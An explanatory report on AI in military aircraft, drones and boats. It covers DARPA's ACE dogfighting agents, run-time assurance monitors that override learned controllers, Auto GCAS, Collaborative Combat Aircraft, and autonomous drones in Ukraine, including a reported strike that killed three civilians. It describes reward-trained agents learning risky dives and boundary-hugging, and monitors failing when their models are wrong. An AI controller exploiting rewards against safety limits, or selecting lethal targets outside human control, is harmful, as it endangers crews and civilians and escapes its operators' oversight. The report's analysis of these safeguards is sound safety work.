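A diving fighter can lose more than 100 metres of height if a monitor takes control one second late. DARPA nevertheless chose close-range air combat to test whether learned controllers could fly safely. Its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) grew out of simulated dogfights in 2020. In September 2023, ACE software flew a modified F-16 against an F-16 with a human pilot.

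Dogfights, in which the pilots can see each other, are no longer the main form of air combat. *BVR Gym* (2024), which presents a simulator for training software to fight beyond visual range, describes such combat as the most effective type today. But a dogfight is a severe test for software that must avoid collisions, because two fast aircraft are turning hard close to each other.

### Learning to dogfight

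In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another and then against an experienced human pilot. According to The Washington Times (2024), the software won all five fights against the human.

Reinforcement learning trains such a program by trial and reward. The program, which researchers call an agent, is usually a neural network. It receives numbers such as its own speed, height and attitude and the position of its opponent, and it returns commands for the stick and throttle. Early in training these commands are close to random. The simulator awards points after each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that commands followed by many points become more likely. The algorithm tries to increase the return, G:

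G = r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor d is slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones. If d is 0.99 and the agent takes ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a layered agent, in which one network chooses among several others that specialise in different situations.

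The rewards used in training determine how much risk the agent takes. Suppose the designer gives one point for each second that the opponent stays in front of the agent's gun, and deducts 100 points for hitting the ground. A steep dive gains three more seconds of aim but ends in a crash twice in every hundred attempts. On average it earns 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1 point, so training makes the dive more likely. Doubling the penalty would make this dive less likely, but training would still favor a dive that gains the same three seconds and crashes once in a hundred attempts, so the larger penalty reduces the risk of crashing without ruling it out.

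The 2020 agent flew in a simulator, where the only penalty for a crash was lost points. The Washington Times notes that it had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its 5–0 score is therefore weak evidence of how it would have performed under the restrictions of a real training flight.

### From simulator to cockpit

Training fits an agent to its simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated aircraft rolls slightly faster than the real one, the agent's timing will be wrong in the air. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) measured the resulting simulation-to-reality gap on a small drone in two ways. The first was to replay the motor commands from a real flight in the simulator and compare the simulated rotation with the drone's actual rotation. The second was to give one controller the same inputs in simulation and in flight and measure how far the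 two trajectories drifted apart. Some gap remained by both measures.

More recent tests with a fixed-wing interceptor show how many things can go wrong at once. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers could not at first tell whether a failed attempt came from the learned controller or from the system that tracked the target. They replaced the real target with a virtual one, a position that existed only in software, so that they could test the controller by itself. Two other differences also mattered:

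- Earlier flights had supplied data 10 to 20 times a second, but the controller had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. At a fighter's speed of 250 metres per second, an aircraft travels 25 metres between readings at the slowest of these rates and 5 metres at the fastest.
- In simulation, each engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target. In the air it flew straight through the virtual target and then turned violently to find it again, a situation that its training had never included.

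One remedy is to vary the simulation, as developers of walking robots do when they vary the simulated ground and load. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a system that lets an agent train in several simulations with different characteristics. This is intended to make the agent less dependent on the peculiarities of any one simulation.

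ACE took its agents to the X-62A, also known as VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Developers uploaded their software in early December 2022 and made several flights within days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, describes the tests before each live flight. Teams first ran the agent against a purely simulated aircraft, then repeated the simulation with real flight hardware connected.

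The X-62A made 21 test flights for the ACE programme between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers retrained the agents daily, updated the flight-control software overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. This is as fast as the 24-to-48-hour updates that West and colleagues want for robots in the field, but ACE had the support of a test school and two pilots aboard to catch mistakes.

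Those pilots monitored the aircraft's systems and switched between agents to compare them. They never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the programme's own officials, and the software changed so often that 21 flights cannot establish how rarely any single version fails.

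The fights against a crewed F-16 came last. The Washington Times reports that they progressed from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes. FLYING reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over one second apart.

Officials published the number of flights and the closest distance but declined to tell Defense News how often the software had won. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing. That is a fair answer for a safety experiment, but it leaves no published basis for calling the agents better or worse than human pilots in real aircraft. The test pilot's 2025 paper also says the X-62A work did not cover real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. An agent in such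 tests does not have to find its opponent by radar or decide whether the other aircraft is an enemy.

Two later programmes are meant to fill some of these gaps. AIR will study several agents working together with incomplete information, and VENOM will use F-16s with their operational equipment. ACE flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA.

### Taking control while recovery is possible

Run-time assurance is designed to prevent crashes rather than just penalize them. It leaves the learned controller unchanged and places other software between that controller and the aircraft's control surfaces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard layout, the Simplex architecture. An unverified, complex controller normally flies the aircraft, while a backup controller continuously computes a simple safe response, such as rolling level and pulling up. A monitor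 compares the aircraft's state with its limits and operates a switch between the two controllers. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are far simpler than a neural network.

The timing depends on what the backup can still achieve. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from it, would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a condition it can hold, such as level flight. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

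u = u_learned, if u_learned leads to a recoverable state
u = u_backup, otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft. The monitor predicts one step ahead. If the learned command leads to another recoverable state, the monitor lets it through. If not, the backup takes over while the aircraft is still in a recoverable state. The aircraft stays recoverable in both cases, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The argument holds for any learned controller, however badly trained, as long as the monitor predicts correctly. A monitor that waited until the aircraft had broken a limit would offer no such guarantee, because the backup might no longer be able to recover the aircraft.

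Take an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at a constant 250 metres per second. The limit is the ground, and the backup is a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Gravity offsets about one of the five, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to bend the flight path into an arc:

radius = 250² / 39 ≈ 1,600 m
height lost = 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 215 m

The aircraft also descends 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres every second before the pull-up begins. If that delay lasts one second, the monitor must act above roughly 340 metres. Engineers then add a margin for map errors, wind and anything else the calculation omits.

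The 340-metre figure assumes a 30-degree dive and an aircraft that reaches 5 g instantly. A half-second lag in reaching 5 g adds nearly 60 metres. In a 60-degree dive, the monitor must act at about 1,000 metres. A damaged or overloaded aircraft that can manage only 3 g needs about 550 metres to recover from a 30-degree dive. If its monitor waits until 340 metres, the backup will take over too late to keep it from hitting the ground. A very large margin would avoid this, but it would also take control away from pilots who are flying low on purpose.

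Some backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that verification. The aircraft stores the last safe plan and follows it if a new plan fails the check. The method prevented collisions in their simulations of groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

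A sudden switch can be rough on a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced it with a gradual transfer and tested it on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software mixes two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup

The backup's share of control, λ (lambda), is e^(−βh), where h is the distance left before the aircraft can no longer recover and β (beta) sets how early the software steps in. If β is 0.02 per metre, the backup has 14 percent of the control with 100 metres to spare, 67 percent with 20 metres, and all of it with none. In most of the tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the aircraft away from both a height limit and the edge of its permitted airspace.

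The software completed all 14 test points in five flights, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft above a floor of 18,700 feet and inside a geofence, a boundary around permitted airspace. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. When the pilot kept pushing towards the height floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed, which the software did not control. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the model, the same weakness that Rohrs and colleagues found in adaptive controllers.

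The pilot in these flights was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a related monitor with a neural-network pilot, but in a simulation of the X-62A. In one scenario the network flew towards another aircraft and the monitor had to steer it clear. Human pilots usually stay well away from the ground, but a neural-network pilot may learn in training to fly along any boundary if doing so earns more points. Its monitor could therefore have to intervene much more often.

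### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has supervised human pilots for more than a decade. It works much like the worked example. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. To recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, starting "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. One of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.

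Auto GCAS addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. These accidents account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Some happen because the pilot is disoriented, but pilots can also lose consciousness when a hard turn drains blood from the head. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an F-16 trainee who lost consciousness this way and survived after Auto GCAS flew the recovery.

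The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, possibly because its page is more recent. The numbers are small, but in each case a simple backup recovered an aircraft that its pilot was no longer flying safely. The system has been in service on the F-35 since 2019.

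The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. This claim is much harder to judge from a list of saves, which omits crashes that the system failed to prevent and times when it interrupted a pilot who was in no danger. Auto GCAS also cannot protect an aircraft from terrain that its map shows incorrectly. If GPS jamming gives the system a false position, it may pull up too late or for no reason.

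### Rules a monitor cannot enforce

Run-time assurance needs a limit that software can calculate. Singletary and colleagues write each limit as a function that is positive on the permitted side. For a height floor, the function is the aircraft's height minus the height of the floor. For separation, it can be the distance to another aircraft minus the minimum allowed. Limits on speed, g-force and airspace boundaries can take the same form.

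A monitor cannot check whether a target is really an enemy. A designer could have an image classifier score each aircraft from 0 to 1 as a likely enemy, and have the monitor allow firing only above 0.95. But if the classifier wrongly gives an airliner 0.97, the monitor will allow the shot, even though it has applied the threshold correctly. A second classifier might catch some of these errors, but it would be another learned system that somebody had to verify.

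No manoeuvre can undo a missile launch the way a pull-up can recover an aircraft from a dive, so the last recoverable state is the one before firing. A monitor can still block a launch outside an approved area or against a track that no operator has selected. These limits reduce the ways a mistake can happen, but the operator may have approved the wrong track.

Similar limits appear outside combat. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most filters of this kind protect the vehicle, for example by preventing collisions, but not its mission. It proposes checking whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These added checks are useful, but they still cover only what software can count or measure on a map.

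### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Neither aircraft has a cockpit from which a safety pilot could take over. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion to continue developing them, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

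Their software is layered, with an autopilot that keeps the aircraft flying and mission autonomy software that determines where it goes and how it works with others. In February 2026 Shield AI, a US company, flew its Hivemind mission software on the YFQ-44A for the first time. Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that the test included changes to the mission in flight. The company says it designed Hivemind to reroute around moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with other aircraft, which describes the software's intended use rather than results from that flight.

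On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics reviewed the crash jointly with the Air Force, and its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May (Defense One, 2026).

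According to the official explanation, which does not cite machine learning as a cause, the fault was in basic flying, not in tactics or targeting. Weight and balance determine how sharply an aircraft responds to its controls, so an autopilot with the wrong values for either can move the controls too much or too little.

Air Force Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the service's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". There is a good case for this when nobody is aboard, because losing a prototype is better than finding the same fault in operational aircraft. But the benefit depends on finding faults before production, and the service had little time for that. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reported the contracts on 18 June, four weeks after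 the YFQ-42A resumed flying.

Weapons tests came next. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a purely digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile* (2026), the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the engagement, and the aircraft fired. In November the YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026).

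These tests show that an operator's command can reach the aircraft and that the missile separates safely. They do not test target identification, because the testers define what the digital target is. Flying with crewed fighters is also at an early stage. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reports that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in September.

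Other countries have made comparable flights. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab used Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, to fly a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range exercises with a pilot aboard. That December, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft developed in Australia, destroyed a flying target drone with an AIM-120 missile. The Australian shot went further than the American ones because its target was a real aircraft.

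The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general as saying they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator picks the target and the software handles the steps that follow, which Directive 3000.09 would class as semi-autonomous. They would conflict if the pilot defined a type of target and an area, and the aircraft chose what to shoot.

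The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times, but the operator can do this only while the data link works.

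## Drones that keep working under jamming in Ukraine and Russia

Operators on both sides of the war in Ukraine routinely lose contact with their drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, lists jamming among four main reasons so many drone strikes fail. Both armies have responded by moving parts of the operator's job into software on the drone. Usually this software finishes an attack that a person began, but Ukrainian investigators have also recovered Russian drones with no radio, which nobody could have steered after launch.

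### What jamming removes

A jammer broadcasts strong radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the signal meant for it. Small drones usually depend on two signals. One is the control link, which carries the operator's commands to the drone and the camera picture back, and without it the drone has no pilot. The other comes from navigation satellites. It gives the drone a reliable position but is very faint by the time it reaches the ground. An enemy can also transmit false satellite signals, which is called spoofing. This can be worse than jamming because the drone may fly to the wrong place with no sign of a fault.

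Some Russian jammers protect a single valuable object out to 200 or 300 metres, according to CSIS, and larger ones cover wide areas. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukraine's jamming also frequently interferes with its own drones.

Some remedies for jamming preserve the link between drone and operator. The drones that Skydio, a US manufacturer, sent to Ukraine in 2022 used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming, but its later model resists jamming better. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Romaniak and Levus, in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, rate cable as the most reliable protection available, but it restricts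 a machine's movement and keeps its operator close to the fighting. The cable's weight also reduces range and payload, as Bondar (2026) points out in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Despite these limits, a drone on a cable resists jamming and stays under its operator's control, while relying on onboard software instead gives more range but less control.

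### Navigation and tracking without the link

Inertial sensors measure a drone's acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. A jammer has no signal to block, but small measurement errors also add up. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the position error after t seconds is about

error = ½·a·t²

With a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

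A camera can correct this drift. Software can compare successive pictures and use the apparent movement of the ground to work out how far the drone has travelled, a method called visual odometry. It can also compare the view with stored satellite images, as some of Ukraine's long-range drones do. Both methods need ground with recognisable features. CSIS reports that Skydio's camera navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not see enough detail from higher up, and that the company later extended it to 300 metres. Fresh snow or smoke can presumably hide such details at any height.

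Tracking a target is a separate task. Russia and Ukraine have focused increasingly on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In the common arrangement, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, a pilot flies by camera until a target comes into view, then confirms it. The software then takes over, finding the same object in each new image and steering the drone towards it. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its product to CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software flew the drone the rest of the way.

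A tracker of this kind does not need to recognise what it follows. The Molniya, a cheap Russian aircraft made of foam and plywood, homes in on a moving object that contrasts with its background. Bondar writes that the aircraft's software does not classify the object as a tank, a truck or anything else. A person has already identified the target, so this is reasonable as long as the tracker stays on the same object. Software that chooses its own target must also classify objects, which is much easier to get wrong than tracking.

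### How much onboard guidance helps

CSIS estimates that onboard guidance raises the strike success rate from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. But some of the interviewees sell the guidance, and CSIS cites no flight records or trials in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without it. Commanders may also save their better drones for easier targets or clearer days, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is.

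CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but its own ranges imply anything from 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 percent) to eight times (from 10 to 80 percent). The study also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance. A pilot who already hits half his targets would succeed only 1.4 to 1.6 times as often with it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from replacing skill that new pilots lack, which would fit the study's finding that soldiers can learn to use these functions in a day or less.

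CSIS also reports that units need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones per hit on average, or about eight at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. The success rates and drone counts agree, but they may be one estimate expressed in two ways. A hit means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius. A drone will probably hit a tank but may only disable it.

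The figures for later periods give the number of drones, not the number of hits. According to Bondar, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 of the more expensive Lancets in September 2025, and every mass-produced Molniya now has basic guidance. Ukraine started small, ordering 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a January summary of a New York Times report, describes growing frontline use of drones that complete an attack without their operator. Armies under this much pressure would be unlikely to keep buying guidance that did not work, so it probably helps a good deal, but the 70–80 percent figure is an informed guess.

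### What Operation Spiderweb left to software

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, and if a drone lost its radio signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact.

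The word "prioritise" makes this division less clear than it first appears. If an operator marked a row of parked aircraft and the software picked one, the software made the final choice, but within limits a person had set minutes earlier. Such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under US policy. This choice is also comparatively safe at an airfield, because parked bombers do not move and look very little like anything civilian.

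Other Ukrainian long-range attacks rely more on people. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he normally receives a 15-to-20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, and a person mainly handles the final approach.

### V2U and the argument over full autonomy

Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a small Russian propeller aircraft with a warhead, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Russia first used it in February 2025. In mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day and training their software in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

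Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Her best evidence is that the V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. This is strong evidence that nobody steered the later drones, but much weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without an operator. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* warns that people often call a platform autonomous when it merely follows a program.

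V2Us reportedly run YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds objects in pictures. Bondar writes that it lets the drone recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them. This is a little odd, since YOLOv5 normally gives each object a category. She also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets themselves, but V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator could have been involved.

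In July 2026, CSIS wrote that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia had come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it wrote that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Bondar was an author of that paper, the April report on Russia and the 2025 study of Ukraine, so the conflicting claims don't come from rival analysts. The July paper counts a machine as genuinely autonomous only if, given just a goal, it can plan its route, navigate, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A drone could fall well short of that standard and still kill someone whom no person had selected.

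### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far is a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas for an operator's link. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation. Experts said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

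The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, such as propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching its target. A skilled remote pilot might have avoided the building and hit the propane, possibly killing more people. The phrase "guided entirely by AI" accurately describes the last part of the flight, but it leaves out the human decision to attack a petrol station, a civilian site.

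All the evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, code and stored images are better evidence of target selection than a missing modem. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern.

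Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers earlier, in 2024. Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones later surveyed the area and reportedly found the apparent victims, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is a manufacturer's claim, made at a press event, and CSIS concluded in 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. More recently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

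### When nobody can call it back

Suppose a pilot confirms a truck on an empty road and the link then fails. If the drone needs 40 seconds to reach the truck, which is moving at 64 kilometres an hour, the truck will travel about 700 metres and may enter a village. A pilot who still had video could turn the drone away, but a tracker that follows contrast and motion cannot detect that there are houses nearby. If a bus passes in front of the truck, the tracker may follow the bus instead.

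Soldiers have long accepted that an artillery shell cannot be recalled, but a shell lands within a minute or two and does not search for another target. A V2U has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres, so at 100 kilometres an hour it could be in the air for half an hour. In that time a unit might surrender, a ceasefire might begin, or friendly troops might move into the area. If the drone has no receiver, nobody can send it new instructions. The operator can limit the search by area or time before launch, but an area limit depends on accurate navigation. A drone that has drifted 1.8 kilometres may search the wrong village while its software calculates that it is inside the permitted area.

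Designers can make a drone that loses its link continue the attack, abandon it, or keep flying until the link returns. The Molniya continues the attack. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system that can hold its course through a jammed area so that the pilot can resume control on the other side. This keeps the choice of target with a person, but it helps only if the drone can fly out of the jammed area. Abandoning the attack is safest for bystanders, though it lets a jammer end the mission. A failed attack can also leave a hazard behind, as in Zaporizhzhia, where some of the AI-equipped drones came down largely intact without exploding.

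### Decoys, fog and civilian cars

Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery and camouflage. A CSIS study lists these among the main problems for automatic recognition, along with fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns. The study also reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true at different times, since a model may detect older decoys but miss new ones. According to the study, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new battlefield data for this reason. The study reports that recognition works at up to two kilometres in the best case, but at an average of one kilometre in combat.

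Distance is a poor measure of how often the software is wrong. Ukraine's defence ministry follows good practice by testing its models on a separate set of pictures that includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, but CSIS does not report the results. It does report a false positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. A false alarm from Zvook may lead a crew to switch on a radar unnecessarily.

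Even a good error rate can mislead. Imagine software that correctly flags 95 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles. Its makers could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy wherever it is used, but the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. With 10 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, the software will flag on average 9.5 of the trucks and 10 of the civilian vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If it searches a military convoy with no civilians nearby, it will flag no civilian vehicles.

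Some errors are unrelated to image quality. ZIR, a Ukrainian product, can identify infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, according to CSIS. But both soldiers and fleeing families use civilian cars in this war, and a camera can classify a car correctly without showing who is in it.

Keeping a person in control of a drone does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. UN monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, and documented operators deliberately targeting people in cars and on bicycles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian strikes in and around Kherson that appeared deliberately aimed at civilians or civilian objects.

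But the control link did help investigators. Human Rights Watch relied partly on drone videos posted by Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels. The videos showed that the operators could see what they were attacking, and a drone without a link would not have transmitted them. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's computer only because it was unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it. If Russian drones were similarly protected, investigators would have much less to examine.

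### Robots for supply and evacuation

Unarmed ground robots also lose their control links. Ukraine introduced more than 40 types of ground robot between February 2022 and early 2025, including 33 that it approved in the first nine months of 2024. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS writes that the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines, but it does not say how many were lost. Ukrainian companies had barely begun work on autonomous navigation for ground robots.

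Romaniak and Levus, two researchers at Lviv Polytechnic, designed software for supply robots that changes mode as the link gets worse. With a good connection, a person drives. With a poor one, the robot helps with stability and avoids obstacles. When the connection fails, it follows a planned path or comes to a safe stop. The robot also stores commands briefly so that it does not halt at every short interruption. They compared this with a system that made no adjustments:

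| Condition in simulation | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good link | Delay before a command takes effect | 120 ms | 150 ms |
| Poor link | Video data sent | 8.0 Mbit/s | 0.4 Mbit/s |
| Interrupted or jammed link | Commands lost or expired | 45% | 8% |
| Interrupted or jammed link | Time to recover control | 3–5 s | under 1 s |

Romaniak and Levus tested only in simulation and acknowledge that real interference is messier, with losses that come in bursts. Their baseline also kept sending full video over a failing link, which makes it easy to outperform. To reduce video, their software sends only the parts of the picture it classifies as relevant, such as recognised obstacles, so if it fails to detect a person lying beside the track, the driver may not see him either.

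When a robot carrying ammunition or water loses its control link, stopping is usually an acceptable fail-safe, since someone can recover it later. But if it is carrying a wounded soldier, he may bleed to death or come under fire in the open while it waits. If the robot drives on by itself, nobody can check whether he is still strapped in.

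## Uncrewed boats and ships that must run without a crew

Unlike a ground robot, an uncrewed boat drifts when it stops, and nearby vessels have to notice it and steer around it. In US Navy tests off California between May and July 2025, more than a dozen drone boats stopped when they should have kept going, one sped up while a support boat was towing it, and another ran over a boat that had stalled.

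Larger uncrewed ships stay at sea for weeks or months, with nobody aboard to change a clogged filter or restart a generator. DARPA has built one, Defiant, that is supposed to operate this way for up to a year.

### Boats for Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones, and the software to control them, by August 2025. Reuters reported that month that military leaders wanted swarms of these drones to hinder a possible Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait.

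The US Navy's model was Ukraine, whose drone boats have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Those boats cost close to $250,000 each, and a person steers most of them by remote control. The Navy instead wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

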